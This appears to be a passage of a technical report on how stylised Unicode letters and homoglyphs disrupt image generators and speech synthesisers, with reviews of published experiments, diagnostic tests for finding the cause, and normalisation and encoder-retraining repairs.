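Many researchers replace listeners with a model that predicts how natural a recording would sound to people, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. UTMOS is a common one. These scores can stay high when the words are wrong, as Arigala and colleagues found in their homoglyph experiment.

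They compared a conventional text-based synthesiser with their picture-based one on the LibriSpeech-PC test set, which has 1,127 audiobook recordings of 4 to 10 seconds. Both synthesisers were trained on the same 585 hours of English speech. Besides the homoglyphs, they tested digits that resemble letters, such as 3 for e, with the same replacement probabilities of 10% to 100%. The table shows the results for unaltered text and for replacement probabilities of 10% and 100%.

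| Text | WER, text-based | UTMOS, text-based | WER, picture-based | UTMOS, picture-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.53% | 4.061 | 2.28% | 4.013 |
| Homoglyphs, 10% | 26.67% | 3.972 | 5.00% | 4.005 |
| Homoglyphs, 100% | 119.55% | 3.214 | 34.88% | 3.81 |
| Digits, 10% | 15.35% | 4.009 | 9.87% | 3.991 |
| Digits, 100% | 101.15% | 3.466 | 77.18% | 3.706 |

At a probability of 10%, homoglyphs made the text-based model's WER about ten times as high as on unaltered text, while UTMOS fell by less than 0.1. At 100%, the speech had almost nothing to do with the text, yet its predicted naturalness was still 3.214. Recordings of real people reading German sentences, used in another part of the same study, averaged only 2.481. Volunteers made the German recordings, so poorer sound quality may explain their low score, but UTMOS clearly doesn't measure whether the words are right if it ranks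 these recordings below unintelligible speech.

In *Are These Even Words?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness more directly by generating fluent but meaningless speech and scoring it with UTMOSv2, a later version of UTMOS, and DistillMOS, a similar model. Neither model's scores distinguished the gibberish from real speech. In a separate test with ten listeners and 125 recordings, the scores barely correlated with the listeners' WER (0.150 and 0.012). UTMOS can help detect noise or a robotic voice, but a high score is not evidence that the synthesiser read a stylised word correctly.

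#### What the homoglyph figures mean for stylised letters

Replacing each letter with a probability of 10% alters far more than 10% of the words. If every letter can change, a four-letter word has a 34% chance of containing at least one homoglyph (1 − 0.9⁴), and a five-letter word has a 41% chance. The text-based model's WER of 26.67% may therefore mean that it misread most of the altered words and few of the others. The study spread the changes over the whole sentence and reports only the total WER, so its figures don't separate errors in altered words from errors in unaltered ones.

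The WER of 119.55% at the other end means that the transcripts contained at least one added word for about every five words in the reference, because wrong and missing words together cannot exceed 100%. The added words may come from extra sounds the synthesiser produced, or from Whisper, which the researchers used to transcribe the audio and which sometimes adds words when the audio is poor.

Homoglyphs did more damage than digits to the text-based model, perhaps because more letters have a homoglyph than a matching digit. Digits did more damage to the picture-based model, which makes sense because a 3 looks less like an e than a homoglyph does. The damage stylised letters do to a picture-based model could fall anywhere between that of homoglyphs and digits, since a bold c has nearly the normal shape while a white letter in a dark square does not.

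These results do not give a failure rate for CosyVoice or any other commercial system. The text-based model is a research system with a vocabulary of 75 characters, whereas CosyVoice 2 can represent every stylised letter as bytes. Sixteen people rated how natural both research models sounded on a small set of samples, but the study reports no listening test for the altered text.

### Length and run time

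A recording's length can reveal faults without any recogniser. The recording will usually be slightly shorter than the plain one if the synthesiser skips "cat", and will be much longer if the synthesiser reads out the characters' names. The tester divides the length of each stylised recording by that of the plain recording with the same seed, and compares these ratios with the normal variation between plain recordings.

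In *TTSlow*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (not the Gao and colleagues who tested Stable Diffusion) studied how altered text prolongs speech generation. They used SpeechT5, which produces speech step by step and determines when to stop, and VITS, which predicts the duration of each unit of text in advance. They took 100 sentences from each of three collections of English speech and changed about 5% of the characters, using homoglyphs in some cases and other ordinary characters in the rest. They either made the changes without optimisation or searched for those that prolonged the speech most.

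The table gives the change in average recording length, calculated from the published averages. The figures in brackets are the share of recordings that became more than 20% longer.

| Synthesiser and collection | Changes without a search | Changes found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechT5, LJ Speech | +31% (80%) | +79% (98%) |
| SpeechT5, LibriSpeech | +32% (64%) | +62% (86%) |
| SpeechT5, English Dialects | +15% (39%) | +53% (73%) |
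| VITS, LJ Speech | −1% (8%) | +47% (95%) |
| VITS, LibriSpeech | −2% (10%) | +50% (91%) |
| VITS, English Dialects | −12% (9%) | +31% (59%) |

In the middle column, which is closer to ordinary use, SpeechT5 produced longer speech but VITS did not. CosyVoice 2, like SpeechT5, generates speech step by step, so it may be more likely than a system such as VITS to produce overlong speech, but Gao, Chen and colleagues left synthesisers based on language models for future work.

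The baseline for these comparisons is somewhat uncertain. The lengths for unaltered text are identical for both synthesisers, which suggests that they come from the original human recordings. However, a slow voice probably does not explain the increase for SpeechT5. When the researchers left the text alone and made small random changes to the voice, SpeechT5's recordings were 15% to 28% shorter than the originals.

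The researchers examined intelligibility in a case study of one sentence. Gemini 1.5 Pro transcribed the recordings and rated how understandable they were on a scale from 0 to 10. The unaltered sentence scored 9, the version altered without a search scored 6, and the version from the search scored 3. In the second recording, "by Schoeffer" became "be show ever", and in the third, parts of the sentence repeated. The researchers also heard long silences and noise in some recordings. One sentence rated by an automatic judge is weak evidence, but garbled words, repetition, long silences and noise are useful faults to listen for.

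#### Measuring the time

Longer speech usually takes longer to generate. With SpeechT5 on LJ Speech, the search also increased run time and energy consumption, according to charts that Gao, Chen and colleagues published without exact figures.

Many developers report speed as the real-time factor, which is the generation time divided by the length of the audio. In *TTA-Bench*, a test of systems that generate sound effects, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) run each system five times to warm it up and then average over 20 runs on the same graphics card. A tester can copy this procedure but should also report the generation time in seconds. If a plain sentence takes 2 seconds to generate and its audio lasts 4 seconds, the factor is 0.5. If the stylised version takes 5 seconds and its audio lasts 10, the factor is still 0.5, although the user waits 2.5 times as long.

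A maximum length, such as 30 seconds for the "magical cat" sentence, prevents a faulty run from continuing indefinitely. Recordings that reach the limit should be counted separately, because their true length is unknown and an average that included them would be too low.

### Speech benchmarks with unusual symbols

Several recent benchmarks contain text that is hard to read aloud, but most of their symbols have an established reading. CN-NewsTTS Bench, from June 2026, tests 992 items in sentences that the tester does not clean up first. Of seven commercial systems, Volcano had the highest strict accuracy, at 87.9%, and AWS Polly had the lowest, at 24.4%. Alibaba's CosyVoice service reached 47.2%, with nearly half of the items unresolved.

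The averages conceal large differences between types of text. All seven systems read every percentage correctly, but four failed on every sports score, mostly by reading the hyphen as "to". A system might likewise read bold letters correctly and consistently misread regional indicators, or the reverse.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a benchmark that the system's developers built. The test items include email addresses, version numbers and formulas such as ΔG = ΔH − TΔS. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares a transcript of the audio with a human-written list of acceptable readings, and is supposed to ignore the recogniser's mistakes. The developers' system scored highest, with 68.7% in Chinese and 65.7% in English, so even it got about a third of the expressions wrong. These scores also depend on transcripts, so Gemini would miss any error that the transcript hides.

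Other evaluations remove unusual characters before the synthesiser receives the text. *Voxtral* (2025) used a language model to rewrite some written test questions without symbols that a synthesiser could not read, before converting the questions to speech. In one part of *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini converts the text into spoken form, with instructions to clearly describe characters outside the basic keyboard set. For a stylised "cat", describing each letter literally would be wrong, because the listener should hear "cat".

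Speech research uses emoji mainly to control expression. *EmojiVoice* (2025) uses them deliberately, to select a speaking style for each phrase, so it does not measure how an unexpected emoji affects the words around it. TTA-Bench tests prompts with changes such as random capitals, misspellings and extra spaces, but it uses ordinary characters and evaluates sound effects rather than speech.

No published speech benchmark appears to include words in stylised letters. Yang and colleagues list mathematical symbols and formulas among the areas that current tests neglect, and mathematical letters used as decoration are even more neglected. A tester can add stylised words to an existing benchmark and accept only the plain word as the correct reading. CN-NewsTTS Bench has a suitable format because it scores a marked item in each sentence rather than the whole sentence.

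## Finding out why the output changed

A test can show that stylised letters spoil an output without showing where the word went wrong. There are four main explanations:

- **Lost word:** the system has no way to represent the characters, so the word becomes a blank.
- **Fragmentation:** the word arrives in so many rare pieces that the system no longer recognises it.
- **Learned association:** the characters bring a meaning of their own, such as nationality.
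- **Literal reading:** the characters really do encode something else, since C and A side by side make the Canadian flag.

Zhang and colleagues propose all of these causes except literal reading, each for a different type of language model, but they did not measure any of them inside an image generator or a speech synthesiser. Several causes can affect the same prompt. The control prompts help distinguish many of them, and a tester who can run the parts of a system separately can distinguish more.

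### A lost word

The clearest documented case is the text-based synthesiser that Arigala and colleagues compared with their picture-based one. It adds filler tokens to the end of each text until there is one token for every short slice of audio, and it often replaces characters outside its vocabulary with the same filler. If "cat" were stylised in "a magical cat who could fly", the model would receive "a magical ___ who could fly", with three blanks identical to the filler after "fly".

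A synthesiser can learn to pronounce a character from recordings without knowing what it looks like. In a multilingual version of the text-based model, the vectors for plain letters and their accented forms had an average similarity of −0.002, compared with 0.989 in the picture-based model, so the text-based model started with no link between a and à. It still had a word error rate of only 9.74% in German, because its training data included 250 hours of German speech. The smaller English-only version had a rate of 71.49%. Recordings of people reading text in regional indicators are presumably rare, so a synthesiser has little chance to learn those characters this way.

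A lost word is unlikely to explain the Qwen-Image demonstration. The system's byte-level tokeniser should not produce "unknown" tokens. And if the word had disappeared, the generator would have received "Please draw me a", which has no connection to flags.

A tester can check for a lost word by running stylised "cat" and stylised "dog" with the same seed and settings. If the system replaces each letter with the same blank, both prompts contain the same tokens, and the outputs should match apart from small numerical differences between runs. If the outputs clearly differ, some information about the letters reached the model. The two words need the same number of letters, because a different number of blanks could also change the output.

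Some systems delete unusual characters before the tokeniser runs. The stylised prompt then gives the same output as the same prompt without the stylised word, provided that the spaces match. If the system allows it, printing the cleaned text and the tokens shows directly whether the characters were deleted.

### Fragmentation

Splitting a word into more tokens does not necessarily stop a model from recognising it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three language models on ordinary text that they had split either randomly into more tokens than normal or into single characters. "Cat", for example, can reach a model as one token or as c, a and t. The table shows how much of its original performance each model kept, on average, over 20 benchmarks.

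| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the weaker models look better than they are, because guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but only about 14% of its advantage over guessing. Qwen2.5 lost 2.6 percentage points on the same questions. The Qwen2.5 result is the most relevant here because Qwen-Image and CosyVoice 2 both contain models from that family.

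Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model still recognises a word after an unusual split. They asked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a word and correct any typing errors. The base version, trained only to continue text, succeeded on 90.8% of words, and the version trained to follow instructions on 92.0%. But when the models had to tell a real misspelling from an oddly split word, they were right only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to chance. The models apparently recognised the split words but treated them as misspelled.

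Zhang and colleagues cite this work in support of their tokenisation score, but it is only weak evidence that fragmentation is to blame. The experiments changed how the text was split, not the characters themselves, and the stronger models coped well. Stylised letters are a harder case because performance fell as the splits became finer, and a mathematical bold "cat" can produce twelve tokens, while a plain one can produce at most three. The bytes of a bold c may also hardly ever occur as separate tokens in a model's training data, whereas tokens for plain c, a and t occur throughout it.

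A tester with access to the model can repeat the experiment of Zheng and colleagues on an image generator or a synthesiser by entering c, a and t as separate tokens. A longer word, such as "butterfly", can be split into as many as nine. If the split plain word works but the word in mathematical bold fails, splitting alone is not the cause, and the model probably never learned to connect the bold characters with ordinary letters. If the split plain word fails too, splitting is a plausible cause even without unusual characters. Typing "c a t" is a weaker test because it also adds spaces.

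Any two existing generators differ in more than their tokenisers, so comparing their outputs can't isolate the tokeniser's effect. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for language models in *TokSuite* by training fourteen models with different tokenisers but the same architecture, training data, training budget and starting values. Doing the same for image generators would be the best test, but it would be far too expensive for most testers.

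### Learned association

A model may connect regional indicators with countries, even when they spell "cat", because it has mostly seen them in flags.

Tokenisation may explain the change. All regional indicators share their first three bytes. If a tokeniser has joined those bytes into one token, that token has appeared mainly in flags, and every letter of the stylised "cat" would contain it. Squared letters share only the first two of these bytes, as do most emoji, and mathematical bold letters share only the first. If shared tokens cause the problem, regional indicators should produce flags, squared letters might produce emoji-like pictures, and mathematical bold should produce neither. This prediction follows from the byte codes, and no one appears to have tested it.

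#### Made-up words

Early evidence suggests that parts of words can convey meaning to an image generator. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for an object. "Uccoisegeljaros", built from four words for "birds", made DALL-E 2 draw birds. Other invented words only resembled names from a particular language. "Woldenbüchel" produced images of what looked like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced images of an old Italian town.

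Tokens may explain these results, but the evidence is mixed. Word pieces that ignored token boundaries produced birds just as well. The associations also varied between generators. "Farpapmaripterling" produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a different, smaller system. Millière published example pictures rather than success rates, and all the words used the Latin alphabet. The examples show that a generator can respond consistently to an unfamiliar string, so an unexpected picture is not necessarily random.

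#### Associations in the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues measured associations directly in CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They first plotted CLIP's vectors for single characters and found that characters from the same script clustered together. This shows that the encoder distinguishes scripts, but not that it associates them with cultures.

They therefore used an association test from research on word vectors. For each word w, the test compares its similarity to two sets of characters, A and B:

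s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

A might contain Latin characters and B Greek ones. The test then compares two sets of words, X and Y, which are linked to the corresponding cultures:

d = (mean s(x) − mean s(y)) / standard deviation of s over all the words

A large positive d means that each set of characters is closer to the words for its own culture. If X and Y contain the same number of words, d cannot exceed 2. The p-value is the proportion of random divisions of the words that would give a result at least as strong. Struppek and colleagues ran the test on CLIP and on M-CLIP, a version trained on about a hundred languages.

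| Script | d, CLIP | p, CLIP | d, M-CLIP | p, M-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

CLIP's associations are strong and statistically significant for all five scripts, while M-CLIP's are not significant for any. M-CLIP may still have some associations, especially for the African characters, where d is 0.40, but the contrast with CLIP is large enough to suggest that the training data matter.

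Multilingual training may not help with regional indicators. An encoder trained on Greek text learns that Greek letters form ordinary words about any subject, but regional indicators mostly form flags in every language, so training on more languages could just add more examples of flags.

A tester can adapt the association test by using regional indicators as A, plain capitals as B, words such as "flag", "nation" and "border" as X, and words such as "animal", "kitchen" and "music" as Y. A high d would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Repeating the test with mathematical bold as A would be a sensible check, because a similar d would mean that the association is not specific to regional indicators.

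### Literal reading

A generator that draws a Canadian flag for "cat" written without separators may just have followed the pairing rule. Learned association and literal reading both produce flags, but they should lead to different results in the following tests.

| Prompt in regional indicators | Learned association with countries | Literal reading of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" without separators | Flags of various countries | The Canadian flag |
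| "Cat" with separators | Flags still appear | Flags disappear |
| "Frog" without separators | Flags of various countries | The French flag |
| "Deer" without separators | Flags of various countries | The German flag, perhaps with Eritrea's |
| "Wolf" without separators | Flags still appear | No flags |

"Wolf" is the most useful word in the table because no two neighbouring letters in it form a region code, so it tests the pairing rule without separators. Tests with separators are less conclusive, since a model may have learned that C followed closely by A suggests Canada, even with a space between them.

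Which flag appears is also informative. Suppose "cat", "frog", "deer" and "bear" most often produce the flags of Canada, France, Germany and Belgium. If those four flags were unrelated to the letters, the chance of each appearing with the right word would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. With six words and six different flags, it would be 1 in 720.

Another test is to compare the unseparated "cat" prompt with "Please draw me a 🇨🇦", which uses the real flag emoji. If the two prompts give very similar sets of pictures, the generator has probably combined C and A and ignored the T. The tester can also check whether the tokeniser turns C and A into the same token or tokens in both prompts. The unseparated prompts are only for finding the cause and should not count towards the failure rate.

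The cause affects whether it is fair to call the picture unrelated to the prompt. If the model read the characters literally, the flag is related to their code points, and any fault lies in an ambiguous input that the user's screen and the model handle differently. If the model used a learned association, the picture is related to the style of the characters but not to the word they spell. "Unrelated" fits best when the picture matches neither the code points nor any recurring association, for example if the stylised "cat" produces a bridge with one seed and a bowl of fruit with the next.

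### The text encoder or the drawing network

An image generator could fail because its text encoder produces the wrong vectors, or because the denoising network, which draws the image, responds badly to usable vectors. The best causal evidence is about the encoder.

Struppek and colleagues calculated the difference between the vectors of a non-Latin character and a Latin one, then added it to the vectors of a plain prompt. With differences based on Korean and Arabic characters, Stable Diffusion produced the same kinds of cultural change as it did with homoglyphs in the prompt, even though the text contained only ordinary letters. Changing the encoder's vectors was therefore enough to cause the shift. The evidence is a set of example pictures, which do not show how reliably the method works.

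They also retrained the encoder on five homoglyphs and left the rest of the generator unchanged. This removed nearly all of the Relative Bias, their measure of the cultural shift. The result doesn't settle whether the encoder alone caused the shift. Text can reach the pictures only through the encoder, so if the encoder gives the same vectors for both spellings, the drawing network receives the same input for both. The retraining would therefore have worked even if the drawing network had greatly exaggerated a small difference between the original vectors.

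#### Comparing damage to the text and the picture

Gao and colleagues tested whether the encoder alone was to blame for the effects of small spelling changes on Stable Diffusion. They searched for changes in two ways. One search made the altered text as different as possible from the original according to CLIP. The other tried to spoil the pictures while keeping the two texts similar, and maximised

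α × similarity(altered text, original text) − β × similarity(pictures, original text)

where α and β set the importance of each part. For each search, the researchers then plotted picture similarity against text similarity and measured the slope of the line.

With typing errors in simple prompts, picture similarity fell by about 2 points for every 10-point drop in text similarity in the encoder search (a slope of 0.21), and by nearly 5 points in the search aimed at the drawing process (a slope of 0.46). Gao and colleagues conclude that their changes affect the drawing process as well as the encoder.

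The paper reports the slopes inconsistently. One sentence describes the encoder search's slope as the steepest, and the next describes it as the flattest. The paper also gives the largest difference between slopes as 0.15, although 0.46 and 0.21 differ by 0.25. The example figures and the conclusion both indicate that the encoder search had the flatter slope.

The experiment also has a more basic limitation. The second search rewarded changes that damaged the pictures but not the text score, so a steeper slope is unsurprising. The text score reduces the whole prompt to one vector, while Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token. A spelling change could therefore damage the vectors for "cat" while leaving the overall vector almost unchanged. The result shows that a single text score is a poor guide to the damage in the picture, but it does not prove that the drawing network was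 at fault.

#### Checking the encoder directly

Qwen-Image's encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, is a language model that can also answer questions, so a tester can ask it to write the stylised word in ordinary letters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* used a similar method, asking chatbots about individual characters to find out which ones they recognised. Whole words are better than single letters here, and the tester should use the exact version of Qwen2.5-VL that the generator contains.

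If Qwen2.5-VL cannot identify "cat", the encoder is the most likely source of the fault. If it can, the fault may lie further along, but this is not certain, because a language model can use several layers and output tokens to work out an answer, whereas Qwen-Image uses only the vectors from the last layer. The tester could therefore train a simple classifier to recognise nouns from the last-layer vectors of plain prompts, then apply it to those of the stylised prompts. If the classifier detects "cat" but the generator doesn't draw one, the drawing network is the more likely source.

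Qwen2.5-VL can process images, but it receives the prompt as tokens, not as a picture, so it can't recognise the letters by their appearance. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested whether training on images helps such models to visualise what a text describes. The models were given the coordinates of lines that formed rectangles and trapeziums, and asked how many of each there were. Qwen2.5-VL did about as well as a version of Qwen2.5 without image training, and far worse than when it saw the finished drawing. Pixtral, another vision-language model, showed the same pattern. This is only indirect evidence, because shapes made from coordinates are very different from letters.

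A tester can give Qwen2.5-VL the stylised word once as text and once as a screenshot to see whether it has trouble with the letters' shapes or their code points. If it reads only the screenshot correctly, it recognises the shapes but has trouble with the code points.

Another test is to replace the stylised prompt's vectors for "cat" with those from the plain prompt and generate the picture. If the picture now shows a cat, the damage was in the vectors for "cat". If flags still appear, other vectors must carry the effect too. Qwen2.5-VL processes text from left to right, so a stylised "cat" at the end of "Please draw me a cat" can change only its own vectors and those of any template text that follows. A prompt such as "A cat on a red chair" is more informative because the vectors for the words after "cat" can change as well.

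The encoder's weaknesses also depend on its training. *Robustness in Both Domains* shows the most damaging character changes for three versions of CLIP, the original and two retrained ones. In a caption about a child in a pink dress, the changes all altered the word "child", but they produced "ch:ld", "ch&ld" and "8hild". A tester who finds a problem with one encoder should repeat the encoder tests after any update.

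### How damage spreads in speech

In the CosyVoice demonstration, the stylised "cat" also damaged the words around it. No published experiment appears to have measured how this happens, but the design of speech synthesisers suggests three possible explanations.

#### Mixing in the text encoder

Many text encoders combine each character's vector with those of its neighbours. The models that Arigala and colleagues tested do this in four successive blocks. If each block covers seven characters, as is common for this type, one character can affect up to twelve characters on each side. In "there was a magical cat who could fly", a stylised "cat" could influence all of "a magical" and "who could".

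Mixing like this can damage words on both sides of the stylised word, and the damage should decrease with distance. CosyVoice 2's language model instead processes text from left to right, so the stylised word can change the text vectors of the later words "who could fly" but not those of the earlier word "magical".

#### Loss of alignment

A synthesiser must track which part of the text it is speaking. In the text-based model, the filler tokens make this harder if a blank in the middle of a sentence looks the same as the padding at the end. In CosyVoice 2, having unusually many tokens for one syllable could make the model stay on the fragments too long or skip the next word. Repeated words, missing phrases and long silences would be typical signs.

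Alignment can also explain damage to a word before "cat". In non-streaming mode, CosyVoice 2 receives the whole text before it begins to speak, so the fragments could affect how it pronounces "magical". In streaming mode, it may not have received the fragments by then. If "magical" is clear in streaming mode but garbled in non-streaming mode, the later text probably caused the damage.

#### Dependence on earlier sounds

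Once CosyVoice 2 has produced a distorted "cat", it has to continue from sounds that were rare in its training data, which may make the next words worse. This effect can only occur in words after the stylised one.

A tester with access to the speech tokens can check this route. If "cat" ends 2.4 seconds into the plain recording, the first 60 speech tokens cover the recording up to that point. The tester gives the model the stylised sentence with these 60 tokens and lets it continue. If "who could fly" is now clear, the distorted sounds caused the damage, but if it is still garbled, the problem comes from the text tokens. Giving the model the plain sentence with the distorted speech tokens then shows whether distorted sounds alone can cause the damage.

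#### Indirect evidence

A training experiment by Arigala and colleagues suggests that problems with a few characters can affect much more of the speech. They adapted their English text-based model to German by adding 23 characters, which made up only 1.4% of the characters in the 10 hours of training data. The share of wrong characters in the transcripts rose from 31.50% before this training to 88.70% early in it, then fell to 8.54%. The researchers blame the added characters for the high early errors. The picture-based model, which needed no additions, did not get worse.

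Even if every new character had affected a different word, about nine words in ten would have been unaffected, so the disruption must have reached text without any new characters. But this happened while the model was being trained, and adding the characters could have disrupted the whole vocabulary. The result therefore does not prove that one strange word in a prompt disrupts the words around it.

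Zheng and colleagues also found that base language models could repeat unusually split words correctly, but often wrote nonsense such as "haviin" when continuing a text made of such words. At best, 31.7% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. A speech model that continues from text might similarly recognise "cat" and still produce distorted sound, although nobody appears to have tested this.

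### From symptom to cause

The table lists common results, with the most likely cause of each and a check that could confirm it. If two rows apply to the same system, the tester should carry out both checks.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised "cat" and "dog" give identical outputs on the same seed | Lost word | Print the tokens and look for "unknown" or filler tokens |
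| The output matches the prompt with the word deleted | A clean-up step removed the characters | Print the text after clean-up |
| The object is missing in every style, with no consistent replacement | Fragmentation, or characters the model never learned | Enter plain "cat" as the tokens c, a and t |
| Flags match the first two letters of each word | Literal reading | Try "wolf", which contains no region code |
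| Flags appear for "wolf" and for separated letters | Learned association | Run the association test on the text encoder |
| The picture contains the letters "CAT" | The generator treated the word as lettering | Compare with plain capitals |
| The encoder identifies the word, but the picture is wrong | The last-layer vectors or the drawing network | Look for the word in the last-layer vectors |
| The voice reads out the names of the characters | A clean-up step replaced the characters with their names | Print the text after clean-up |
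| There is a short gap in otherwise clear speech | Lost word | Compare stylised words of equal length |
| Only the words after the stylised one are damaged | Dependence on earlier sounds, or changed text vectors | Supply the speech tokens from the plain recording |
| Words on both sides are damaged | Mixing in the text encoder, or loss of alignment | Compare streaming and non-streaming modes |
| Words repeat, or the recording runs to the time limit | Loss of alignment | Enter the plain word in smaller pieces and see whether the recording gets longer |

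## Repairs and what they cost

The easiest repair is to replace stylised letters with ordinary ones before the tokeniser runs. If the cleaned prompt is identical to the plain prompt, the system receives the same tokens and, with the same seed, should produce the same output. This works whether the cause was a lost word, fragmentation or a learned association. Retraining the text encoder, or building a model that reads the shapes of letters, takes far more work. The published tests of both used homoglyphs and other small character changes rather than whole words in stylised letters.

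### What NFKC converts

NFKC replaces a character only if Unicode's main data file, UnicodeData.txt, lists a simpler equivalent for it. The entry for the mathematical bold c, for example, has the label "font" and points to U+0063, the ordinary c. The file lists no equivalents for regional indicators, so NFKC leaves them unchanged. The table shows the result for one letter of each family.

| Family | Example | After NFKC | Further step needed |
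|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bold | 𝐜 U+1D41C | c | None |
| Circled | ⓒ U+24D2 | c | None |
| Squared | 🄲 U+1F132 | C | Perhaps change to lower case |
| Full-width | ｃ U+FF43 | c | None |
| In brackets | ⒞ U+249E | (c) | Remove the brackets |
| White letter in a dark circle | 🅒 U+1F152 | Unchanged | Extra mapping |
| White letter in a dark square | 🅲 U+1F172 | Unchanged | Extra mapping |
| Small capital | ᴄ U+1D04 | Unchanged | Extra mapping |
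| Regional indicator | 🇨 U+1F1E8 | Unchanged | Extra mapping that spares flags |
| Cyrillic homoglyph | с U+0441 | Unchanged | Check for mixed scripts |
| Greek homoglyph | ο U+03BF | Unchanged | Check for mixed scripts |

Python's built-in function unicodedata.normalize reproduces these results. A tester should run it on the system's own server, because a library with an old copy of the Unicode data file will not convert letters added later.

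NFKC also changes text that nobody decorated. It turns "10²" into "102", which a synthesiser will read as "one hundred and two", and "2½ cups" into "21⁄2 cups". It removes the difference between a bold H and a script H in a formula, and turns the emoji for a circled M into a plain M. An operator can avoid most of this damage by converting only runs of two or more stylised letters. The word 𝐜𝐚𝐭 then becomes "cat", while a superscript, a fraction or a single mathematical letter stays unchanged. The matrix product 𝐀𝐁 would still lose its bold type, but that should rarely matter in an image prompt.

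Normalisation also removes styling that the user wanted. If a user requests a poster with "𝐂𝐀𝐓" on it, normalisation changes the word to "CAT", which loses the bold. The operator can exempt text in quotation marks, or convert it and add "in bold" to the prompt.

### Mapping the remaining letters

Small capitals and white letters in dark shapes need a table that maps each character to its plain letter, which is how NVDA's developers handled them. The same rule about runs of letters leaves the single emoji for blood types and parking unchanged, so "a 🅿 sign" keeps its symbol. Small capitals also occur in phonetic transcription, so a language-teaching service may want to exempt them.

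Regional indicators are harder, because a simple table would turn every flag into two letters. The following procedure converts the letters and keeps the flags that a standard display would show:

1. Find each unbroken run of regional indicators and divide it into pairs from the left.
2. Keep a pair as a flag if it spells a valid region code.
3. Convert all other regional indicators, including one left over at the end, into plain letters.
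4. If single spaces or zero-width spaces separated the converted letters, remove them, so that "C A T" becomes "CAT".

The procedure turns unseparated C-A-T into the Canadian flag and a T, which matches what most users see. This result is wrong on a Windows computer that shows letters instead of flags, and no rule based on code points alone can correct it. The procedure also turns "Wolf" into "WOLF". The last step should remove zero-width spaces only between converted letters. Deleting every invisible character breaks emoji that use an invisible joiner and damages spelling in Persian and several Indian languages.

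The result is in capitals, so the tester should check the control prompt with "CAT". If plain capitals also cause trouble, the procedure can lowercase converted words.

Converting homoglyphs requires more caution, because the Cyrillic а is an ordinary letter in millions of names. A reasonable rule is to convert it only inside a word that also contains Latin letters, as in "cаt". The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of easily confused characters, but it is meant for comparing strings and is unsuitable for cleaning them. It maps m to the letters r and n, so a program that applied it to a prompt would turn "moon" into "rnoon".

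Struppek and colleagues also discuss mapping homoglyphs to valid characters. They warn that a filter on all non-Latin input would stop people from using words from their own languages that have no Latin spelling.

### Tokenisers that already normalise

Some systems already do part of this work. SentencePiece, a widely used tokeniser, applies a variant of NFKC by default, although developers can turn it off when they build a vocabulary. A system that keeps the default receives mathematical bold as plain text but still has trouble with regional indicators.

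CLIP's original tokeniser repairs damaged text encoding and converts text to lower case, but does not apply NFKC. Qwen's tokenisers apply NFC, a milder standard form that joins a letter and a separate accent into one character but leaves stylised letters unchanged. An operator of Qwen-Image or CosyVoice 2 would therefore have to add NFKC.

These are the standard versions, and a copy of a model may have other settings. To check, a user can run "cat" and "𝐜𝐚𝐭" through the tokeniser and compare the token numbers, which takes a minute. If they match, the system already normalises that family of letters.

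Cleaning has to happen before any other component reads the text. In an image generator with a prompt-rewriting model, this means cleaning the prompt before the model rewrites it. In a speech synthesiser, it means cleaning the text before any step that replaces symbols with their names, because the letter C is hard to recover once its symbol has been replaced with "regional indicator symbol letter C".

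### Retraining the encoder on known characters

Struppek and colleagues developed a method called homoglyph unlearning, which teaches an existing text encoder to treat chosen homoglyphs as the Latin letters they resemble. The method starts with two identical copies of the encoder. One copy, E, stays fixed as a teacher. Training changes the other copy, E′, to minimise

L = −mean cos(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ mean cos(E(z′), E′(z′ with h))

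The first part of the loss uses ordinary prompts z and keeps the new encoder close to the old one. The second part has one term for each homoglyph h. Each term replaces one Latin letter in a prompt z′ with h and rewards the new encoder for producing the vector that the old encoder gave the unaltered prompt. With five homoglyphs, the lowest possible loss is −6, reached when all the vectors match exactly.

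The researchers applied this to the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with five homoglyphs of the letter o. Each of the 500 training steps used 768 prompts, with 128 plain prompts and 128 for each homoglyph. Nearly all of the cultural bias disappeared, though small effects remained in some cases, such as for the African letter.

To check whether the retraining did any harm, they measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower values are better. FID rose very slightly, from 17.05 to 17.22. However, it does not measure whether each picture matches its prompt, so it could miss a loss that affects only a few words.

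This design keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, so the rest of the generator needs no retraining. An encoder trained from scratch would produce different vectors, and the drawing network would have to adapt to them. Switching to a multilingual encoder, which showed no significant cultural associations, would also require the drawing network to adapt.

#### Extending the method to stylised letters

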